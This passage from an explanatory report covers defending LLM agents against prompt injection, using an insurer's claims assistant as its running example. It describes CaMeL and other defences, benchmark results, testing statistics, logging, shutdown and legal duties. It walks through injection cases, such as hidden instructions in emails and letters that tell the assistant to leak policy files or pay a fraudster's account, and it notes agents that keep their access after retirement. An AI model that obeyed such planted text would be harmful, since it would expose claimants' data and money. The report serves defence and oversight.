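| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search or action that the request starts |

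Suppose the insurer uses plan-then-execute, and a handler asks the assistant to send a policyholder a summary of her claim. The model sees only this request and writes a plan to read her claim file and then email a summary to the address on her policy. The software locks the plan and carries out the two steps. If the file contains a garage's letter with a hidden instruction to send every policy file to a stranger, the software won't follow it, because the plan has no such step and already specifies the recipient. But the letter could still change the summary, perhaps by making it say that the insurer has rejected the claim.

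Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many documents. Suppose the insurer wants to collect the month's repair invoices and email them to its accounts department. The software gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary software discards any other answer and gathers the files marked yes. Another model, which never sees their contents, then prepares the email. A hostile file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files, because no model reads two of them together. For the same reason, no model can detect that two garages have charged for the same repair.

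The restrictions affect some jobs more than others. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most requests to work with a plan fixed in advance, because untrusted emails should rarely determine which steps the assistant takes. The restrictions limit an agent that answers questions from a database more. If no model may see the query results, the agent can't judge whether they answer the question or whether to run another query. A customer-service chatbot that accepts only requests resembling those on an approved list will turn away customers with unusual problems. The ten case studies reason through such trade-offs on paper, so they are more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they will occur.

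### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the best-known example of code-then-execute. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to send a repair estimate to the garage named in the claimant's latest email. In CaMeL, a planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

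```
email = get_latest_email(claim)
address = ask_reader("Find the garage's email address", email)
estimate = get_document(claim, "repair estimate")
send_email(to=address, attachment=estimate)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. At the second line, it passes the email to a reading model that has no tools, and accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. The planning model never receives that answer. If the email contains an instruction to send the stranger every policy file, the interpreter doesn't carry it out, because no line of the program sends every file.

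With the dual LLM pattern alone, the email could still cause the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of the garage's, and the fourth line would send the estimate there. CaMeL prevents this by tracking where each value came from. The interpreter records that the address came from an outside email and checks the insurer's policy before sending anything. The policy might allow estimates to go only to garages on an approved list and require a handler's approval for any other address. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims strong guarantees, and he approves of it because it doesn't rely on more AI to detect attacks.

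CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it wouldn't protect a handler who pasted in text from a malicious website. The insurer must also write and maintain a policy for each tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to become unmanageable in organisations with hundreds of tools. They also warn that information can leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts an outside website once for each item on a private list, the site's owner can count the requests to learn how many items are on the list.

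CaMeL also can't handle a request whose steps depend on untrusted text. If a handler says "do whatever this claimant is asking for", the planning model can't plan the steps because it doesn't see the claimant's message. The insurer can partly solve this by writing a program in advance for each of a fixed list of requests, such as a progress update or a change of appointment, and having the reading model choose from the list.

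### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 35 goals for an attacker. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67 per cent of the tasks. Three later studies ran CaMeL themselves. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with their own defences on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a different benchmark, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others.

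| Test | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, no data policies | 88.4% | 67.0% | Not part of this test |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5, no data policies | 87.5% | 82.1% | Not part of this test |
| *Kairos*, data policies on | 87.0% | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version of CaMeL | Not shown | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

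CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the loss of function ranged from small to severe, depending partly on the planning model. GPT-5.5 completed only six fewer of the 112 tasks with CaMeL than without it, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas Fable 5 completed 24 fewer. CaMeL's original results, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, also varied widely. It completed 74.3 per cent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini but only 1.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

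Data policies probably matter too. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out, so their agents had a fixed program but no rules about where data could go. *Kairos* enforced the policies and recorded a much larger loss. In a real deployment, a person could approve some of the blocked actions, so an automated benchmark may exaggerate that loss. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* also promote competing designs, and an adapter written for a rival's system may not get the best out of it. By contrast, one of Peters-Gill's colleagues on the study, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

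CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had it write long programs with a branch for each likely situation. They report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance when the system had five attempts at each task, but 28 per cent on the first attempt. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could steer the agent into the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The insurer's system could have the same weakness without using a screen. If its program pays claims below £200 and refers the rest to an engineer, a claimant can choose the branch by changing the amount claimed.

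Using CaMeL in every agent doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the first two agents. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and using an interpreter to keep them apart.

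In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The insurer would need the same separation if its claims assistant passed summaries to an agent that handles payments.

### How filters and instructions compare

Filters and added instructions are easier to install because the agent keeps its freedom to choose each step. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three layers of them on RAG systems. The first compares retrieved passages with known attacks. The next puts markers around the passages and tells the model to treat them as reference material. The last checks the answer for signs that an attack has worked. They ran 847 attacks against seven models and added the layers one at a time:

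| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless passages wrongly flagged | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Passage filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and instructions | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three layers | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The layers clearly helped, and they added only about 2 per cent to GPT-4's response time. But an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.7 per cent chance of success, would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and most of the ones that still worked were the more sophisticated ones. The adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker would do considerably better. The models date from 2023 or so, and the performance figure comes partly from general-knowledge tests, so it is a weak guide to how well a claims assistant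 would do its job with the layers in place.

Newer systems get better results on fixed attacks. In one set of tests, the filter in *CommandSans* (2025), which removes suspicious passages from text, reduced the success rate of attacks from 16.0 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79 to 74 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent tests without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work. CaMeL's main advantage over a filter is that when an attack gets through, the deceived model has no tools, whereas a deceived agent behind a filter can use any tool it has. An assistant that only drafts text for staff may need no more than a filter, but one with access to payments needs limits that still hold when the filter misses something. The insurer can use both, since a filter in front of the reading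 model would reduce the number of false values that reach the program.

### The claims assistant redesigned

The insurer doesn't need a general-purpose agent to handle claims, so it can use fixed programs and limit the LLM to reading and drafting. A claimant logs in to the insurer's website and sends a message, and the login determines which claim file the system may open. A reading model with no tools turns the message and any attachments into a form that contains the type of loss, the date, the amount and one request from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks the form against the policy and selects the next step. A drafting model, also without tools, receives only that claim's file and writes a reply. A handler approves the reply and any payment.

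Each attack path that opened when the prototype went into production now has a safeguard, but each safeguard removes something useful and leaves some risk:

| Attack path | Safeguard | Function lost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' emails contain instructions | A reading model without tools fills in a fixed form | Unusual requests wait for a handler | False facts on the form |
| The assistant can open every policy file | Login, permission-aware search and a token for one claim | Comparing claims to find similar cases or fraud | A stolen login, or several people's data in one file |
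| The assistant can approve payments | A handler approves each payment, and the money goes only to an account already on record | Immediate payment of small claims | A tired handler approves a bad payment |
| Draft replies carry data out | Software sets the recipient and removes outside links and images | Links to outside services, such as a garage's booking page | A misleading reply that the handler doesn't notice |
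| Emails and notes affect later work | Source labels stay attached, and searches stay within one claim | Learning from earlier claims | A planted falsehood affects the same claim again |
| Logs contain private passages | Logs have the same access limits as the files | Developers can't freely read real cases to fix faults | Misuse by staff who have access |

Suppose a fraudster with a genuine policy sends a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant to reveal a neighbour's medical report and pay £5,000 into a new account. The reading model may follow these instructions as far as it can, but it can only fill in the form. The token doesn't give access to the neighbour's file, and the form has no field for a new account number. The fraudster could still make the model enter £5,000 as the amount, and the handler would have to question that figure.

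One claim file can also hold private information about people on opposite sides, such as one driver's medical report and the other driver's letters after a car accident. If both drivers can write to the assistant, permission to open the whole file is too broad, and the insurer must set permissions for each document or even each passage. Someone would have to sort old files by hand, or the insurer could leave such claims out of the system.

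Handler approval is probably the most expensive change, at about £50,000 a year if handlers check every small payment. The insurer could make some payments automatic again if the decision doesn't depend on what the claimant wrote. For example, ordinary software could pay an approved garage when the garage submits an invoice through its own account and the amount matches a price an engineer has already agreed. The LLM would have no part in that decision, so a planted instruction couldn't change it.

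None of these safeguards can verify that a permitted statement is true. A claimant who says that a £180 phone was stolen, when it is in a drawer at home, hasn't injected any instruction. The form accurately records what the claimant said, the policy covers theft and the handler has no reason to refuse. The insurer can also send false information to the policyholder. A garage might wrongly write in a letter that the policy covers flood damage, and the drafting model might repeat this in a reply to the policyholder. The software can reduce that risk by copying facts about cover from the policy record into the reply. But if the model writes the statement about cover instead, and a busy handler approves it, the insurer has promised to pay for damage that the policy excludes.

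## Release tests, monitoring and legal duties

The redesigned claims assistant protects claimants only if the insurer builds the safeguards as planned, checks that they work and notices when a later change removes one. A firm that understands prompt injection can still fail to do this, because a prototype often becomes a production system through small extensions that nobody treats as a decision to deploy it.

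### From prototype to release

To avoid putting the system into production without deciding to, the insurer can give each step an owner and agree in advance on the conditions that would stop it. The owners and conditions below are examples, but official guidance recommends all of these steps in some form.

| Step | Owner | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of IT | Nobody can list the data, tools and accounts the assistant uses |
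| Threat model | Head of security, with the claims team | An attacker has an open route to a loss the insurer couldn't accept |
| Questions to suppliers | Procurement manager | The supplier won't say what it logs or how it reports incidents |
| Security testing | A tester from outside the project | A test attack opens another claimant's file or gets round a payment rule |
| Limited internal release | Claims manager | Staff can't trace a test action or stop the assistant |
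| Wider release | Claims director | An odd action from the internal release still has no explanation |
| Withdrawal | Claims director | The job isn't finished while any old credential still works |

The claims director owns the last two steps because the claims department gains most from the assistant. If the security team owned them, it would take the blame for a launch that somebody else wanted.

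ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory of AI assets and the connections between them. For the claims assistant, that would include the model version, the system prompt, the search index and every tool and token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise firms to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. Refusing access makes the inventory much more useful, because a team that forgets to register its agent will soon notice that the agent doesn't work.

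The threat model comes before the questions to suppliers because it shows which answers matter. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests asking what data the supplier stores and for how long, how quickly it fixes security problems, and whether customers can see logs of prompts, retrieved sources and tool actions. The insurer should also ask which threats the supplier hasn't been able to resolve. ETSI requires developers to pass that information on, so a supplier that claims to follow the standard should have an answer. For any current LLM, that answer should include prompt injection.

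An internal release tests whether staff can work with the assistant, but if only employees write the input, it barely tests how the assistant handles hostile email. The insurer could have the assistant process copies of real claims emails, with some test attacks mixed in, while handlers settle the claims in the usual way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving AI systems more access and independence in stages, and withdrawing them after failures. The insurer should therefore wait to widen the release until the assistant has met the conditions for it, even if that means missing the launch date.

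Firms often forget to shut down an abandoned pilot properly because it no longer has a team. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction* that agents which nobody retires properly can keep their access and go on acting. The insurer should first revoke the assistant's tokens, then delete its account, its tool connections and the search index, from which a thief could reconstruct claimants' files. It may have to keep some logs. Shutting down an agent is easier if it never shared an account with other software. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes an American proposal to give each agent its own identity, which would let a firm cancel one agent's credentials without breaking anything else. Giving every pilot's credentials an expiry date would also help, because forgotten pilots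 would lose their access automatically.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers send the claims assistant 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the attacks are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. A higher p would make 300 failures even less likely, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on p.

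The rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes. It works because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5 per cent. Thirty attempts with no successes give a bound of about 10 per cent, and the insurer would need 30,000 to reach 0.01 per cent. A single success in 300 attempts would raise the bound from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

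Even if it is correct, an upper bound of 1 per cent isn't very reassuring. The true rate may be lower, but the test can't rule out 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker would probably get through within 100 attempts.

The assumption of independence often fails in the test itself. If the testers wrote 300 attacks by rewording ten ideas, and the assistant treats all versions of an idea alike, they have in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. The testers also weaken the result if they find a flaw, fix it and run the same 300 attacks again, because they have adjusted the system to the test.

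A more serious problem is that an adaptive attacker learns from each attempt, which changes the probability of success, so there is no single p for the bound to limit. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 always works on the assistant and the rest never do. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would miss it 97 per cent of the time. The bound of 1 per cent would be correct, since the true rate for random wordings is 0.01 per cent. But a fraudster who found the wording that works would succeed every time, and could sell it to others.

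The insurer should also hire testers who adapt, given what such attackers did to the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. It can't apply the rule of three to their individual attempts, but it could count each team as one trial. If ten independent teams each spent a week on the assistant and all failed, the upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is 26 per cent. That figure reflects the evidence better, though few firms could afford enough teams to reduce it much.

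Tests of the surrounding software can prove more. The testers can assume that an attacker already controls the model, write the tool calls themselves and see what the software allows. If the payment service compares each account number with the one on record, they can test that comparison directly, because the wording of an email doesn't affect it. These tests cover only the rules and routes that the testers examine, but the testers don't have to guess what an attacker might write. The insurer should spend most of its testing budget on these tests and use attacks on the model mainly to find problems it didn't expect.

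### What the logs must record

Suppose that in June an auditor questions a £900 payment the assistant prepared in March. To find out what happened, the auditor needs to know:

- which claimant, employee or service account started the job, and when
- which version of the model, the system prompt and the software rules was in use
- which emails and documents the model received, including notes saved from earlier sessions
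- which tools it called, with the exact values, and what came back
- which permission checks the software made, and who approved the payment
- who had changed the assistant's tools or permissions beforehand

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's list covers most of these. Versions matter because the auditor may not be able to reproduce the event. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agent may act differently on an identical prompt, so running the March email through the model again in June could produce a harmless result. The model's explanation of the payment is also weak evidence, because an attacker who influenced the action may have influenced the explanation too.

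The agencies recommend logging the agent's internal reasoning as well, but they acknowledge that long reasoning chains produce large, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find. If storage is limited, the insurer should prioritise tool calls and sources. The Isle of Man centre suggests removing sensitive data from logged prompts where appropriate, but careless removal could also delete the hidden instruction that caused the payment. The insurer could instead log a reference to the exact copy of each email and keep the email itself in the claim file, under that file's access limits.

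The assistant must not be able to alter its own record. The agencies advise firms to run agents without write access to the logs, and to hold any log-deletion request until a person has reviewed it. A separate logging service would therefore have to record events for the assistant.

### Stopping and restarting

To stop the claims assistant, the insurer has to revoke its tokens, disable its tools and hold any unsent payments and emails, because closing the chat window won't stop a payment the assistant has already queued. The insurer then has to find out which files the assistant opened and what it changed. If a planted note in a claim file caused the problem, the insurer has to remove the note before restarting the assistant, or the problem will recur.

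Staff should practise cutting off an assistant's access, because one that processes three claims a minute will get through 90 if they need half an hour to find the person who can revoke its token. Only 25 per cent of businesses in the DSIT survey had a formal incident response plan to practise. The share was 76 per cent among large businesses and 21 per cent among micro businesses.

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have a policy for shutting agents down when an agent misbehaves, a monitor fails or somebody tampers with a monitor. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work. An insurer could sensibly adopt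 both rules, since its assistant shouldn't approve payments while nobody can observe it.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that deployers can use them too. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent was following somebody's instructions, even if they were an attacker's. If a planted email made the claims assistant pay a fraudster, the insurer would treat it as an ordinary security incident. The insurer may not know at first which kind of incident it has, so one plan should cover both. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI and is considering how its advice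 on logs should change.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the testers attacked. ETSI requires firms to revisit the threat model whenever they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. A firm that adapts a model counts as both a developer and an operator under the standard, so the insurer can't leave all of this to its supplier.

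The insurer could ask whether a change to the claims assistant affects who writes its input, what data it can access, what it may do, where its output goes or what it keeps in memory. A new tool that books repairs clearly changes what the assistant may do, so the insurer should update the threat model and repeat the tests of the software rules. If the assistant starts accepting photographs from claimants, testers should try sending instructions inside images. A new model changes none of these things, but it may respond differently to every attack, so the old attack results are no longer valid. The tests of the payment rules remain valid if the software around the model is the same.

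Suppliers can change a hosted model without the customer doing anything. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and fixed versions, so operators can test a new model before they switch. The insurer should ask for this in the contract. Repeating every test after every small edit would be too slow, and staff would probably stop reporting edits. Running a short set of automated attacks after each change, and a full test after larger ones, seems a reasonable compromise.

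### What official guidance asks of deployers

On 31 January 2025 the UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The government argued that AI needs its own code because it has risks that other software lacks, including indirect prompt injection, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide* (2025). The government submitted the code to ETSI, which based a technical specification on it and then a European standard, adopted in December 2025.

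NIST is instead writing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. Each overlay selects and adapts the controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (American agencies now have to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence") lists five planned uses, including LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. By 20 October 2026, the only overlay document available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, so deployers of LLM systems couldn't yet use an overlay.

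| Guidance | What it asks of a deployer | Main limitation for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | Assess risks, limit permissions, test before deployment, keep logs, plan for incidents and delete data at the end | Broad requirements with few details about agents |
| NIST overlays | Apply a selected set of existing security controls | No overlay yet for LLM assistants or agents |
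| OWASP lists | Check the design against common risks and their remedies | No release process or owner |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Start with low-risk tasks, add access in stages, approve high-impact actions and keep a register of agents | A very long list, with little help in choosing what to do first |

OWASP, a non-profit group, publishes lists of common software risks, including one for LLM applications and a newer one for agents. These two lists are most useful while writing the threat model. They could also fill a gap in the ETSI standard, which mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in its requirements. The examples in its threat modelling requirement are data poisoning and two attacks on training data. The standard's general duty to withstand attacks covers prompt injection, but an insurer that worked only through the examples could miss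 its main threat.

The documents also differ on how much risk a deployer may take. ETSI lets operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would stop the insurer from letting an agent handle medical reports or payments. But the same guidance explains how people should approve high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some firms to use agents for riskier tasks. The redesigned assistant uses fixed programs and models without tools, which brings it closer to the agencies' advice than the original, but it still handles sensitive data.

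### Which duties bind now

Most of this guidance is voluntary, but some laws already apply:

| Law | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | Now |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main security requirements | Mostly the same manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 |
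| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The insurer's most important legal duties come from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart require an organisation to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, and to test those measures regularly. They also require it to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the assistant reveals a claimant's medical report to a stranger, that is a personal-data breach whatever the cause, including prompt injection.

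The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules mainly concern suppliers. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must report severe security incidents, and must report a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it without permission. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) adds that manufacturers must tell affected users, and that the rules cover products already on the market.

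This should help deployers learn about attacks, but it leaves large gaps. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) notes that the act doesn't necessarily cover software that customers only access remotely, which describes many LLM products. A flaw that researchers find before any criminal uses it doesn't trigger a report either. EchoLeak would not have required one on that basis, since nobody found evidence of exploitation. The insurer could also have duties of its own. If it offers EU customers a mobile app, the app is probably a product under the act, and an assistant on the insurer's servers could count as part of that product if the app needs it for one of its functions.

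The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. They will require deployers to arrange human oversight and keep logs, among other things. They may not cover the claims assistant, because the act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the handling of ordinary property or motor claims.

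A British insurer that buys a hosted assistant could therefore have strict duties over claimants' data but no binding rule on how to test an LLM. It must decide for itself which measures suit the risk, and a regulator might not examine that decision until after a breach.

### Evidence and paperwork

No published study seems to compare LLM incidents at firms that follow these practices with incidents at firms that don't. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether the practices work, as the DSIT survey illustrates. Large businesses were far more likely than micro businesses to have an incident response plan, yet 69 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42 per cent of micro businesses. This is probably because large firms attract more attacks and notice more of them.

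A proper study of whether release processes reduce serious incidents would need many firms. Suppose 5 per cent of deployers have a serious incident each year and a release process halves that. Researchers would need about 900 firms with the process and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The firms would also have to be able to recognise an incident, and many can't trace what their agents do.

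The evidence for individual measures is better. Updating an exposed server fixes known flaws, and an access token limited to one claim file can't open the others. The evidence for threat models and approval meetings is mostly the judgement of experienced people. The evidence for testing is somewhere in between. Testing often finds real flaws, but McKinsey's tools and outside testers missed the flaw in Lilli for more than two years. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments.

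Critics can reasonably object that a process with so little evidence behind it will become paperwork. The ETSI standard gives them some support, because it lets an operator use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds other controls. That justification could be written quickly. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that another NIST document, a non-binding draft on AI and cyber security, could become a benchmark for regulators and for people who sue after a breach. That would give firms a reason to do the work, but also to produce documents that look good in court.

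The best protection comes from steps that change what the assistant can do. A register that blocks unlisted agents is hard to fake, and so is a drill in which somebody revokes the assistant's token and times how long the assistant takes to stop. The insurer can also check its own record. If it has reviewed 20 LLM projects without delaying or cancelling any of them or reducing their permissions, the projects may all have been sound, but it is more likely that the reviewers are approving projects without properly checking them.

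A small firm doesn't need six owners. If its chatbot answers questions from published documents, has no tools and can't see customer records, one person could write the inventory and threat model on a single page. The firm should do more of this work when it connects the chatbot to something valuable, and the page's owner should have the authority to refuse the connection.
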